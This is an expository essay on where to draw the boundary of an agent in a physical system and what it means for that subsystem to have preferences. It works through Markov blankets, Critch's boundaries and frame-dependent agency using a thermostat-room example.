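# Which Part of a Physical System Has Preferences, and How to Draw Its Boundary

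## The problem and the terms it uses

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is something that chooses among actions according to its preferences. Both fields usually take the agent as given. A theorist names a person, a firm or a robot, writes down what it prefers, and works out what it ought to do. In physics, however, a person, a robot and the air around them all consist of the same kinds of particles following the same laws. A complete list of those particles and their positions would not include which of them make up an agent or what that agent wants.

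This leaves two questions that are hard to separate. The first is where to draw the boundary between the variables that belong to the agent and those that belong to its environment. The second is what must be true of the variables inside a boundary before we can correctly say that, taken together, they prefer one outcome to another. Researchers on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, ran into both questions when they tried to define human preferences precisely enough for a machine to use. The computer scientist John McCarthy had encountered a version of these questions forty years earlier when writing about thermostats.

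### The separate agent and the embedded agent

The standard picture treats the agent and its environment as two separate things that exchange signals. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook on machines that learn from reward. At each time step t, the agent receives a description of the environment's state, S_t, and uses it to pick an action, A_t. One step later, the agent receives a number, the reward R_{t+1}, and the state becomes S_{t+1}. The environment amounts to a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ and the reward r after action a in state s.

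Whoever sets up the problem decides where to draw the boundary between agent and environment. Sutton and Barto's rule is that anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily belongs to the environment. This usually puts the boundary well inside the body, so a robot's motors and sensors count as environment, as do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. The computation of the reward also counts as environment, even when it happens inside the animal, because the reward defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent's goal is therefore outside its boundary. One robot may contain several agents, each with its own boundary. In an exercise in the chapter, Sutton and Barto ask where to draw the boundary for a driver, whose actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques at the tyres, muscle twitches, or choices of destination, and whether there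 is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these.

The freedom to choose the boundary causes an engineer little trouble, because the engineer already has a task that determines where the boundary goes. But it doesn't help someone who has an unlabelled physical system and wants to know whether it contains an agent.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the contrast with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen and touches only the controller, and the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head without having to think about himself. Existing theory describes him well. Its purest case is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, which weighs every computable environment and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI itself, so it is more powerful than any of those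 environments. Emmy plays real life. She is an embedded agent, meaning an agent that is part of the physical world it acts on. Such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of parts similar to those of everything else.

Emmy has no channels and is not made of special material, so she has no obvious boundary. Her choice is one more fact about the environment that contains her. Suppose she is one of two robots that run the same code and have had the same experiences. Demski and Garrabrant note that whether she controls one body or two depends on how she draws the boundary around herself. They add that a theorist who asks how a different agent would have fared in the same situation has already divided the universe into an agent and a world with a hole where the agent goes, and that making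 this division is most of the task.

### Preference, utility, reward and policy

Once someone has drawn a boundary around an agent, decision theory has exact terms for describing the agent's preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison of the form "agent A prefers X to Y", where A may be an individual or a collective. A preference ordering ranks outcomes, or lotteries over outcomes, from worse to better. For example, someone might rank Amsterdam as the worst of three holiday destinations, Bangkok as better and Cardiff as the best. The standard theory requires the ordering to be complete, meaning that it compares every pair of options, and transitive, meaning that anyone who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam also ranks Cardiff above Amsterdam.

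A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes that represent their order. For the holidays, 0, 1 and 2 work as well as 0, 1 and 500, because only the order counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows why such numbers are too weak for risky choices. A coin flip between utilities 2 and 4 averages 3, and a coin flip between 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Changing the 5 to 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second flip now ranks higher. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem with lotteries. If a traveller is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok has utility 1/4 · 0 + 3/4 · 1 = 3/4. Any other function u′ that represents the same preferences has the form u′ = a·u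 + b, where a > 0, so only the zero and the unit are arbitrary. Without further assumptions, nobody can compare one agent's utilities with another's, which matters when one physical system contains more than one agent.

A reward function gives a number for what happens at each step, and the agent tries to get a large total over time. In an example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot that collects empty drink cans receives 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery dies and someone has to rescue it. A policy is a rule that gives the system's action for each situation or observation. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy for the same robot. It contains no ranking, and an observer could write it down without mentioning cans or rescue.

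Theorists disagree about what a preference is. On the view that economists call revealed preference, preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. Preferences are then automatically complete, since a chooser must always do something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. The disagreement seems to matter little for people, who both judge and choose. But whether a thermostat has preferences depends almost entirely on which view is right, because it has easily identified dispositions but no obvious judgements. The same entry uses "agent" for an entity capable of deliberation and action, usually a person, so the theory it describes assumes that the agent has already been identified.

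### The exchange of 2019

Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences into a single utility function. The Future of Life Institute's podcast page *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes it as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning in which people supply the assumptions and definitions and the AI does most of the inferring. Armstrong starts with a particular person at a particular moment and looks in that person's mental models for what he calls partial preferences. Each is a comparison between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich and being poor.

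In a follow-up he argued that anyone who means to align an AI with an explicit account of human preferences will need a procedure of roughly this form. It needs a grounded definition of a preference, which behaviour alone cannot supply. It also needs a method for combining preferences that conflict or leave cases open, and another for taking account of meta-preferences (preferences about one's own preferences). Finally, it must reach an output without getting stuck in a loop.

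John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agency, replied to Armstrong that the hard part is deciding which part of the system to draw a box around, and what it means for the contents of the box to have preferences, including what those preferences physically are. He thought Armstrong was wrong to locate the difficulty in building a utility function out of preferences. He suspected that once someone had worked out what it means for the boxed part of the system to have preferences, they might no longer be a useful intermediate concept.

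Wentworth pictured the solution as a program that takes in a very large finite element model, a simulation that divides a physical system into small pieces and computes how each affects its neighbours. The input doesn't label which pieces form an agent, and the system may contain no agents. The program outputs a list of subsystems that behave approximately like agents, each with an approximate utility function and a range of validity, the conditions under which that function still describes the subsystem. The program could treat "subsystem with a utility function" as a functional equation, an equation whose unknowns are functions instead of numbers, and search for subsystems that come close to satisfying it within some region. It would then not need to gather preferences and reconcile them, and contradictions among preferences would become part of the error in the fit.

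Wentworth gave a demanding specification for the equation. It rules out any method that needs a human to identify the agent first. He did not write the equation itself, and writing it would amount to defining the thing in dispute. Armstrong's agenda does need a human to identify the agent first, but it also offers an answer to one of Wentworth's questions by locating preferences in the person's mental models.

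Other participants doubted that safety research needs a definition. They argued that a superintelligent AI could work out what people want, so the task is to give it the incentive to find out and help. Armstrong answered that "what humans want" does not refer to a definite fact about the world until someone adds assumptions that observation cannot provide. If he is right, even a superintelligent AI would need a definition, although its developers might leave much of the detail to the AI.

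### The room with a thermostat

A thermostat is a simple example for comparing the competing definitions. *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes one that turns the heat on when the temperature is a degree below the setting, turns it off when the temperature is a degree above, and otherwise leaves the heat as it is. McCarthy ascribed to it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, the room is too hot, the room is OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. He granted that people understand thermostats perfectly well without this vocabulary, and he offered the ascription partly as a provocation. His serious point was that the same beliefs can be ascribed to all thermostats, even though they measure temperature by many different mechanisms.

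Take, then, a room that contains a temperature sensor, a switch, an electric heater, air, and an occupant who has set the dial to 20 degrees. With McCarthy's margins the heater comes on at 19 and goes off at 21. Somewhere else is the designer who chose that rule. Something here apparently prefers 20 degrees to 15. The candidates, meaning the subsystems that might be the bearer of the preference, can be nested from smallest to largest:

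1. the sensor, which only registers the temperature;
2. the thermostat, which is the sensor with its dial and switch;
3. the heating system, which is the thermostat with the heater;
4. the heated room, which adds the air and so closes the loop from heater to air to sensor to switch;
5. the occupied room, which adds the person who set the dial;
6. the room together with its designer.

The occupant alone and the designer alone are candidates as well, and they are the ones that common sense would pick.

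If the occupant turns the dial to 17, the heating system keeps the room near 17 as steadily as it kept it near 20. One observer may report that the thermostat's preference has changed. Another may report that it still prefers whatever temperature the dial shows, and a third that only the occupant has a preference. All three predict the same temperatures. Wentworth's program would have to choose among such reports. One line of its output might name the heating system, give a utility function that falls with distance from 20 degrees, and restrict that function to days when the heater can keep up with the cold and nobody touches the dial.

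McCarthy also asked about a thermostat with its wires to the furnace cut. He wanted to keep saying that it knows whether the room is too cold, because that description would help someone repairing it. He argued that people may distinguish a broken control system from a mere collection of parts. Both descriptions fit the same parts but differ in what the device was for, and a simulation of the room in its current state need not include that information.

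### Three tests for a definition

A definition of "this subsystem has preferences" may cover too many things. When the heater is disconnected, the indoor air drifts to the outdoor temperature and returns there after every disturbance. If any return to a fixed value shows a preference, the air has a preference for the outdoor temperature. McCarthy's rule against such results is to choose the ascription with fewer beliefs when two explain a system's behavior equally well. Under this rule, a stone, which neither changes nor behaves, is ascribed no beliefs. Drifting air does change, so excluding it takes a further argument that ascribing a goal to it adds nothing to the physics of cooling.

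The opposite failure is to exclude clear cases, of which the room's occupant is the clearest. A definition that required a complete and transitive ordering would probably exclude the occupant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups is indifferent between them but still prefers the unsweetened cup to the last one, which violates transitivity. People with patterns like this plainly have preferences, so a workable definition must allow preferences that are not perfectly ordered. The thermostat is not a clear case either way, because whether it has preferences is in dispute.

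Finally, the verdict should stay the same when the same system is described differently. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that the choice of description matters in reinforcement learning. An engineer can treat a step that processes the data before learning as part of the agent or part of the environment without changing the problem. But the value functions, which give the future reward expected from each situation, can differ between the two versions, and so can the performance guarantees from the same theoretical analysis. The paper's remedy is to analyze one learning algorithm in a way that does not depend on the boundary. In the room, the corresponding step might be a filter that smooths the sensor's readings. Whether the filter counts as part of the thermostat or its surroundings should not determine whether anything prefers 20 degrees. A theorist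 can instead accept that the verdict depends on the description, but must then explain which description to use and why.

McCarthy expected this to cause little trouble. He compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram, where nobody proves that the solution is unique, but two different solutions almost never turn up unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message, and McCarthy himself gave two readings of it, one with the three beliefs and another with separate beliefs about what the temperature is and what it should be. He wrote that it was not clear which was better.

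## Boundaries drawn by statistical independence

One way to look for agents is to find the boundaries first and ask about goals afterwards. The inside of a cell, an animal or a machine interacts with its surroundings mostly through some surface, so someone who knew everything about the surface would learn little more about the inside by examining the outside. We can state this condition exactly in terms of variables and the probabilities of their values. It needs no labels, so a program like Wentworth's could in principle apply it to a bare simulation of physics.

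### Conditional independence and the Markov blanket

Two variables x and y are independent when p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y). They are conditionally independent given a third variable z when p(x, y | z) = p(x | z) · p(y | z) for every value of z. In the thermostat room, the sensor's reading tends to be lower on cold nights, so the reading and the outdoor temperature are correlated. But someone who knows the temperature of the air touching the sensor learns nothing more about the reading from the outdoor temperature.

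A Markov blanket is a set of variables B that makes an inside I and an outside E conditionally independent, so that p(i, e | b) = p(i | b) · p(e | b). The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams in which arrows run to each variable from its parents, the variables it directly depends on, and never form a loop. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, by Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, explains how to read a blanket off such a diagram. The smallest blanket of a variable consists of its parents, its children (the variables that directly depend on it) and its co-parents (the other parents of its children). Co-parents are included because, once an effect is known, learning about one of its causes can change the probability of another. For example, if a room is warm, learning that the heater is off makes it more likely that the sun is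 shining in. In the paper's example network of 20 variables, one variable has a blanket of six. A statistician who knows those six can ignore the other 13 when estimating that variable, which was the original use of the idea.

### A row of five cells

Take five cells in a row, each of which is 0 or 1. A fair coin sets cell 1. Every later cell copies its left neighbour with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value with probability 0.1, so

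p(x1, x2, x3, x4, x5) = p(x1) · p(x2 | x1) · p(x3 | x2) · p(x4 | x3) · p(x5 | x4).

Cells 2 and 4 agree if the two copying steps between them both succeed or both fail, which has probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so knowing one cell helps to predict the other. Once the value of cell 3 is known, however, cells 2 and 4 are independent. For example, the probability that cells 2, 3 and 4 are all 1 is 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.405. Dividing this by 0.5, the probability that cell 3 is 1, gives a probability of 0.81 that cells 2 and 4 are both 1 when cell 3 is 1. Under the same condition, each of the two cells is 1 with probability 0.9, and the product of these probabilities is also 0.81. The other combinations of values work out in the same way. Cells 1 and 5 are linked to cell 3 only through cells 2 and 4, so cell 3 is a Markov blanket between the two cells on its left and the two on its right.

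The same calculation works for cell 2 and for cell 4, so every interior cell is a boundary. Pairs of cells also enclose regions. For example, cells 2 and 4 enclose cell 3, and cells 1 and 4 enclose cells 2 and 3. All of these boundaries satisfy the definition perfectly, and it doesn't rank them. Yet the row contains nothing anyone would call an agent, or even a separate object. The boundaries appear because each cell directly affects only its neighbour, and most physical influences are local in a similar way.

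### Friston's four kinds of state

The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed the blanket as a boundary for living things, as part of his free energy principle. The theory holds that a system that stays distinct from its surroundings behaves as if it were inferring their state. Friston divided the variables into external states, internal states, and a blanket of sensory and active states. External states affect internal states through the sensory states, and internal states affect external states through the active states. Internal states have no direct effect on sensory states, and external states have none on active states. The theory also reinterprets goals as predictions, but the boundary doesn't depend on this.

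Friston's best-known demonstration is a 2013 simulation of a primordial soup, which Bruineberg and colleagues examine in detail. Particles move through a fluid and affect one another at short range, and a third of them can't exert electrochemical forces on the rest. When the simulation stops, Friston tabulates which particles affect which electrochemically. He labels the eight most densely coupled particles internal, then traces their parents, children and co-parents. These particles form a shell around the eight, much like a cell membrane.

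The shell is unsurprising, because with short-range forces the particles that affect a cluster will nearly always be the ones around it. The procedure also ignores the simulation's Newtonian forces, and Bruineberg and colleagues find no justification for this. More seriously, the procedure settled what was inside before it identified the blanket, by choosing the eight particles based on density of coupling and a number fixed beforehand.

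### Critch's directed boundaries

Andrew Critch's *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022) gives a more careful definition, which he hopes will help specify what it would mean for an AI system to respect a person's boundaries. He treats the world as a sequence of complete states, each of which depends only on the one before. He splits each state into an environment E, an interior called the viscera V, and a boundary with two parts. The viscera mainly control the active boundary A, and the environment mainly controls the passive boundary P. Together, the four parts must cover the whole state without overlapping, but they need not be regions of space.

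Critch expects real boundaries to leak, so he measures how much. Conditional mutual information, written I(X; Y | Z), is the number of bits that Y adds to what someone who knows Z can predict about X. It is zero exactly when X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. His two measures are

infiltration = Agg I(V_{t+1}, A_{t+1} ; E_t | V_t, A_t, P_t)

exfiltration = Agg I(P_{t+1}, E_{t+1} ; V_t | A_t, P_t, E_t)

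where Agg combines the values for all times t, for instance by averaging them or taking the largest. If sunlight warms a thermostat's control circuit directly, without passing through the sensor, that counts as infiltration. If the circuit makes a faint hum that the occupant can hear, that counts as exfiltration.

The row of cells can test these measures if its cells change over time. At each tick, cell 1 gets a fresh coin toss, and every other cell copies the previous value of its left neighbour with probability 0.9. Let cell 3 be the viscera, cell 2 the passive boundary, cell 4 the active boundary, and cells 1 and 5 the environment. Infiltration and exfiltration are then both zero, so a cell that merely copies has a perfect boundary with an input and an output. But if an observer looks only at every second tick, the value of cell 1 can pass through cell 2 into cell 3 between observations.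 Cell 3's new value then agrees with cell 1's old one 82 per cent of the time, and infiltration rises to about 0.32 bits. Critch considered adding a parameter for the length of the time step but didn't think it crucial, though in this example it determines whether the boundary is perfect or leaky.

Both measures also depend on the probability assigned to each history of the world. In a simulated room where nothing ever varies, no variable carries information about any other, so every division of the room scores zero.

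Besides separation, Critch requires the boundary and viscera to implement a decision-making process that maintains the whole arrangement, as a cell does when it repairs its membrane. Formally, a decision rule takes the present viscera, active boundary and passive boundary and gives probabilities for the next viscera and active boundary. An error function measures how far the rule's predictions differ from what the system does. If the error stays small over some period, the boundary must have stayed mostly intact, because the rule leaves out direct influences from the environment.

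This further condition is promising, but its mathematical form is weaker than its verbal description. Critch notes that the error measures how well a rule predicts the system, not how well the system chooses. For example, the rule that everything stays as it is predicts a stone almost perfectly. *Understanding agency through Markov blankets* makes the same point about blankets generally, using the example of a rock, which has a fairly clear boundary but isn't sensibly an agent. Critch avoids the word "agent". He thinks many living systems are not very agentic even when they have preferences in a meaningful sense.

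Scott Garrabrant agreed with most of Critch's proposal but doubted that a boundary splits neatly into active and passive parts. He expected some parts to seem under the control of both sides, or of neither. Critch suggested assigning each feature of the boundary to the side that controls it more, using the Shapley value, a standard formula for dividing credit among joint causes. This method always produces a division, but Garrabrant replied that the division is not obviously a natural one.

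### Blankets in a model and blankets in the world

The most general objection comes from Bruineberg and colleagues, who argue that Friston's followers use one name for two ideas. The first, which they call a Pearl blanket, is a feature of a statistical model that a researcher uses to simplify calculations. The second, a Friston blanket, is supposed to be a physical boundary. Pearl blankets have a sound mathematical basis, but it does not support claims about where organisms end. Such claims depend mostly on further premises.

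They argue in part that a blanket exists only relative to a choice of which variables are internal. In their network of 20 variables, labelling a different variable as internal gives a different blanket. The mathematics works equally well at any level of detail. A model of the brain may use one variable for a group of neurons, one for each neuron, or several for the parts of each neuron. The blanket changes with the level chosen, and researchers usually choose the level that explains their data most simply.

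Their example of the knee-jerk reflex shows that even a sensible choice of internal states can put the boundary in the wrong place. Neurons in the patient's spine fire either because the brain sends a motor command or because a doctor's hammer strikes the tendon. Suppose the motor command is internal and the spinal neurons are active states. The hammer also causes these neurons to fire, so it is a co-parent and enters the blanket, which makes it part of the patient's boundary. Treating the spinal neurons as internal doesn't help, because the leg's movement is then the active state, and anything else that could move the leg, such as a kick from a bystander, enters the blanket.

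Some defenders accept that there are many boundaries and don't see this as a problem. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, argues that the Markov property does not pick out a unique or fixed boundary in biological agents. He sees this as an advantage because he thinks minds can extend into tools and surroundings. Kirchhoff and Kiverstein (2019), in *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, also defend nested boundaries at several scales, some of which include objects outside the person. A defender can add that we should not expect a general theory of agents to supply a single boundary, and that extra assumptions are harmless if there are good reasons for them.

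These answers are reasonable for someone studying an organism who wants to describe its many layers, but they don't help with an unlabelled system. A program that returns every nested region of the room has not narrowed the search, and the assumptions that would narrow it are missing.

### Whether a surface guarantees a blanket

Even if the inside and outside of a system affect each other only through a surface, that surface may not be a Markov blanket, as Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) show in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*. They found that Friston's 2013 paper and later works define the blanket differently. Under the 2013 definition, the rates of change of internal and active states don't depend directly on external states, and those of external and sensory states don't depend directly on internal ones. The later definition concerns the long-run probabilities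 of the system's states, and requires internal and external states to be conditionally independent given the sensory and active ones. Biehl and colleagues constructed some systems that satisfy only the 2013 definition and others that satisfy only the later one.

Three cells can show how this can happen. The middle cell takes a fresh random value at every tick, and the cell on each side copies the middle cell's previous value with probability 0.9. The side cells never affect each other, but at any moment they agree with probability 0.82 because both depend on the middle cell's previous value. The middle cell's present value is independent of its previous one, so knowing the present value does not remove the correlation. Critch's measures avoid this problem because they measure how each state depends on the one before, and both are zero here.

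Later versions of Friston's argument add a condition that rules out certain circulating flows between groups of variables. Biehl and colleagues prove that if this condition and the 2013 definition both hold, sensory states can't directly influence internal states and active states can't directly influence external ones. The four kinds of state then form a chain, from external to sensory to active to internal. In a thermostat built this way, the sensor's reading could reach the control circuit only through the output contact. "Sensory" and "active" would then probably be the wrong words.

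Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, replied that some of these observations are correct but none undermines the principle. Biehl and colleagues had left open whether the flaws could be repaired. They also exempted work that assumes an agent from the start, but someone searching for agents cannot make that assumption.

A real interface may not produce a Markov blanket. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021) examined weakly coupled linear systems with random noise, the simplest that can show the dynamics the theory requires. They found that the blanket condition holds only for a narrow range of parameters, and that systems within this range lack the asymmetry between perception and action that living things usually have. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when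 you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) extends the criticism to two standard models from non-equilibrium physics. The difficulty arises because the intuition behind blankets comes from networks without loops or time, whereas organisms act on their surroundings and sense the results, as Aguilera and Buckley (2022) note in *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*.

If exact blankets are rare, one can accept approximate ones. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) assigns every point in space a number from 0 to 1 for the degree of conditional independence there. *Unsupervised agent discovery* (2025) proposes accepting any boundary whose leakage stays below some small amount ε. It argues that all real boundaries leak, which is surely right. It also argues that an agent with a perfect boundary could not learn, but this is mistaken, since an agent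 can learn through its sensory states without any information bypassing them. Using a threshold also makes the list of boundaries depend on ε, and the row of cells shows that even ε = 0 can allow too many.

### Things that move and replace their parts

Animals move, unlike a cell in a row, and Demski (2023), in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets*, presents Sam Eisenstat's argument that movement makes the whole approach fail. Imagine a network with a variable for each small region of space at each moment. If the occupant of the room sits still, it is easy to mark which variables contain the occupant and which make up the skin. But suppose that a knock at the door would send the occupant into the hall and a whistling kettle would send them into the kitchen. A set of variables that covers both routes includes a lot of empty air, while a set that covers only the places where the occupant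 is certain to be leaves the occupant out after the first uncertain step. Finding out which way the occupant went doesn't help, because a blanket depends on the probabilities before anyone learns the values.

A theorist could build the network with a variable that represents the occupant wherever it goes. That would work, but it would require identifying the agent before drawing the blanket.

Wentworth replied that a blanket can consist of any random variables and need not be a fixed set of places. The variables could include the temperature and lighting at the surface of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and added a note to the post saying that the argument had unnecessarily assumed that a blanket must relate neatly to a causal model. But he pointed out that Critch needs a causal model to distinguish inputs from outputs, and a blanket made of arbitrary functions of the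 world may not fit one. Another participant suggested constructing a higher-level causal model whose variables track the agent, and checking that interventions on it match interventions on the underlying physics.

Wentworth still regards agent boundaries as basically Markov blankets, though he granted that the simplest version lacks an account of where the agent is. Locating the agent seems to be most of the problem. Once a researcher has specified the surface of the occupant's skin, they can use statistical independence to confirm that it is a good boundary. They can't use independence alone to find that surface, because a shell of air that follows the occupant a metre away also separates its inside from its outside.

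A further difficulty is that living things replace their boundaries as well as moving them. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) argues that organisms, unlike machines, continually destroy and regenerate their parts, and therefore have no stable Markov blankets.

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, had already proposed a method that doesn't require stable parts. It applies to simple artificial universes in which many variables change together by fixed laws. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to the states of their neighbours. A glider is a pattern of five "on" cells that travels diagonally across the grid. The cells themselves don't move, so the glider soon consists of entirely different cells. Methods that identify objects separately at each moment must then match them from one moment to the next,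 and when two gliders collide there may be no clear match. Biehl observes that Friston's 2013 blankets have the same problem.

His solution is to evaluate whole patterns in space and time. A pattern is a set of particular values for particular variables, which may belong to different moments. It can therefore pass from some cells to others and exist in one possible history but not in another, as the occupant's path requires. The pattern counts as an entity if every part of it makes the other parts more probable. To test this, divide a pattern x into blocks and calculate

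log2 [ p(x) / (p(block 1) · p(block 2) · …) ].

Then take the lowest value over every possible division. Biehl calls this the complete local integration of the pattern, and it must be positive.

In the row of five cells, the pattern in which cells 2, 3 and 4 are all 1 has probability 0.405. The division that gives the lowest value separates one end cell, which has probability 0.5, from the other two, which are both 1 with probability 0.45. The ratio is 0.405 / (0.5 · 0.45) = 1.8, or about 0.85 bits, so the pattern is an entity. If the cells are 1, 0, 1 instead, the ratio for the same division is 0.005 / (0.5 · 0.05) = 0.2. Its logarithm is negative, so this pattern is not an entity. The criterion is more selective than requiring a Markov blanket, which exists around cell 3 whatever values the cells take. But a run of two matching cells and a run of five both score 0.85 bits, so the score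 does not favor the whole run over a piece of it.

Biehl motivates the criterion with the biological observation that partial organisms are much rarer than whole ones. He acknowledges that soap bubbles meet it but are not agents. His thesis then defines perception and action for entities but leaves the pursuit of goals for other work. The calculation is not feasible for large systems without heavy approximation.

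David Krakauer and colleagues, in *The Information Theory of Individuality* (2020), also put persistence through time ahead of a fixed surface. They propose that an individual is an aggregate that carries information from its past into its future, and they treat individuality as a matter of degree. For a system S in an environment E, one measure is how well the system's present state predicts its next state, I(S_{t+1}; S_t). Another is how much the present state adds to the prediction once the environment is known, I(S_{t+1}; S_t | E_t). McCarthy's thermostat carries some information forward, because at 20 degrees its switch stays in whatever position it was in, although at 18 degrees the air temperature determines the position. Unlike Biehl's criterion, these measures start from a proposed division into system and environment and then score it. They also assign some individuality to a scratched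 stone, because its scratches today predict its scratches tomorrow very well.

### The thermostat room

Most of the candidates in the room have a reasonable boundary by Critch's definition. For the thermostat, the viscera are the control circuit, the passive boundary is the sensor and the dial, and the active boundary is the contact that supplies the heater. Very little else connects the circuit with the room. For the heating system, the heater's surface replaces the contact as the active boundary. The heated room and the occupied room are both bounded by the walls, windows and door, although each wall exchanges heat with both sides and so fits Garrabrant's description of a part under joint control. The occupant's boundary is the skin. Even the room together with its absent designer qualifies, because the definition doesn't require the inside to be in one piece.

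A litre of air in the middle of the room also has a boundary of this kind. A thin shell of air surrounds it, and nearly all the heat and moving air that reach the litre must pass through that shell. Drifting air was the earlier example of a system that a definition of preference should exclude, but statistical independence gives no reason to exclude it.

Pearl's original definition is no better. The heater and sunshine both warm the air, which makes them co-parents, so a blanket around the heater must include the sunshine, much as the patient's blanket included the hammer.

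Independence does exclude some divisions. If someone counted half of the control circuit as inside and the other half as environment, much information would pass between the halves without crossing the supposed boundary. A search for agents could reasonably start by discarding such divisions, but many things would remain, including stones, soap bubbles and parcels of air.

To pick out an agent from that list, a theory has to consider how the inside affects the outside. When someone cuts the wires between the thermostat and the heater, the thermostat loses all control over the temperature, but its sensor, circuit and casing stay the same and its leakage barely changes. Turning the dial from 20 to 17 changes the temperature that the heating system maintains, but it also leaves the boundary where it was. If the thermostat has a preference, both changes ought to affect it, but they make almost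 no difference to a measure of separation.

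## Whether the boundary depends on the observer

Measures of separation leave many candidates in the thermostat room, and a theorist might conclude that no further fact determines which is correct. On that view, where an agent ends depends on who is asking and why. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that whether a system is an agent at all depends on choices that someone must make before examining it. They call a set of such choices a reference frame, or frame for short.

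### The four choices in a frame

Abel and colleagues, who work on reinforcement learning, take most of their definition of an agent from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009). An agent must be an individual distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and adjust its behaviour in light of them. Abel and colleagues argue that nobody can check any of these conditions without first making a choice.

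To check individuality, someone has to choose a boundary, such as a Markov blanket, and most systems have many plausible ones. Abel and colleagues concede that this condition may seem different from the others, because choosing a boundary determines which system is being assessed. A parcel weighs more with its box than without it, but that doesn't make weight relative, because these are the weights of two different objects. Similarly, the thermostat and the heating system may be two candidates with different properties, and Wentworth's program could list both. The first premise alone would therefore not make agency relative, and Abel and colleagues do not rely on it alone.

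The second condition distinguishes a bird that flaps its wings from a wall that a wrecking ball knocks over. They argue that whether a system counts as the source of its action depends on which variables a causal model includes.

The third condition is hard to apply because some goal fits the behaviour of any system with outputs. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. A rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any behaviour. To separate meaningful goals from empty ones, an observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations or for useful ones.

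The fourth condition, adaptivity, needs a standard for which changes count. If any change in output in response to an input counts, the thermostat adapts whenever it switches the heater on or off. If only a change in its switching rule counts, the thermostat doesn't adapt, because it always responds to the same readings in the same way.

Abel and colleagues conclude that agency is also relative to a frame, since it is the combination of these properties. They describe the argument as purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work.

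The argument's conclusion is broader than its premises, which concern "nearly all" or "many" systems, or only the existence of certain cases. A verdict that depends on several properties can also stay fixed when some of them vary with the frame. A jammed switch never changes its output, so it fails any standard of adaptation that requires a change, whatever anyone decides about its goals. The argument does make it likely that some verdicts, including the one on the thermostat, vary with the frame. Showing the same for the room's occupant would require defending a frame in which the occupant is not an agent.

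### Jiang's two contexts

Jiang gives the first premise some mathematical support with a very small example. A learner meets one of two contexts, A and B, with equal probability. It has only one action, which gives a reward of 1 in A and 0 in B. The learner can make only one prediction, a reward of 0.5 in both contexts, so it treats them as the same.

If we treat this merging of the contexts as part of the environment, the learner faces a single context in which the action gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. If we treat it as part of the agent, the environment supplies two contexts, in each of which the action gives a fixed reward, and the agent ignores the difference between them.

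A standard theorem guarantees that the learner's expected reward is at least

v* − 2√(C(ε + ε_approx)).

Here v* is the highest expected reward any policy could earn, which is 0.5 under both descriptions. C measures how well the training data cover the available actions, and it is 1 with only one action. ε is the error from limited data, which Jiang sets to 0. The last term, ε_approx, is the average squared difference between the learner's best prediction and the true expected reward in each context.

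If the environment merges the contexts, the true expected reward in the single context is 0.5. The prediction is exactly right, ε_approx is 0, and the guarantee is 0.5. If the agent merges them, the prediction is wrong by 0.5 in each context, so

ε_approx = 0.5 · (0.5 − 1)² + 0.5 · (0.5 − 0)² = 0.25

and the guarantee falls to 0.5 − 2√0.25 = −0.5. No reward in the example is below 0, so a promise of at least −0.5 is worthless.

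The two guarantees are consistent because both are lower limits, and the learner's actual expected reward of 0.5 satisfies both. Moving the boundary changes quantities that theorists use to reason about the learner, but not what the learner does or the reward it receives. Jiang lists several other quantities that depend on the boundary, including the optimal policy and its value. The expected reward of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, because an engineer can estimate that reward by running the policy many times and averaging the results.

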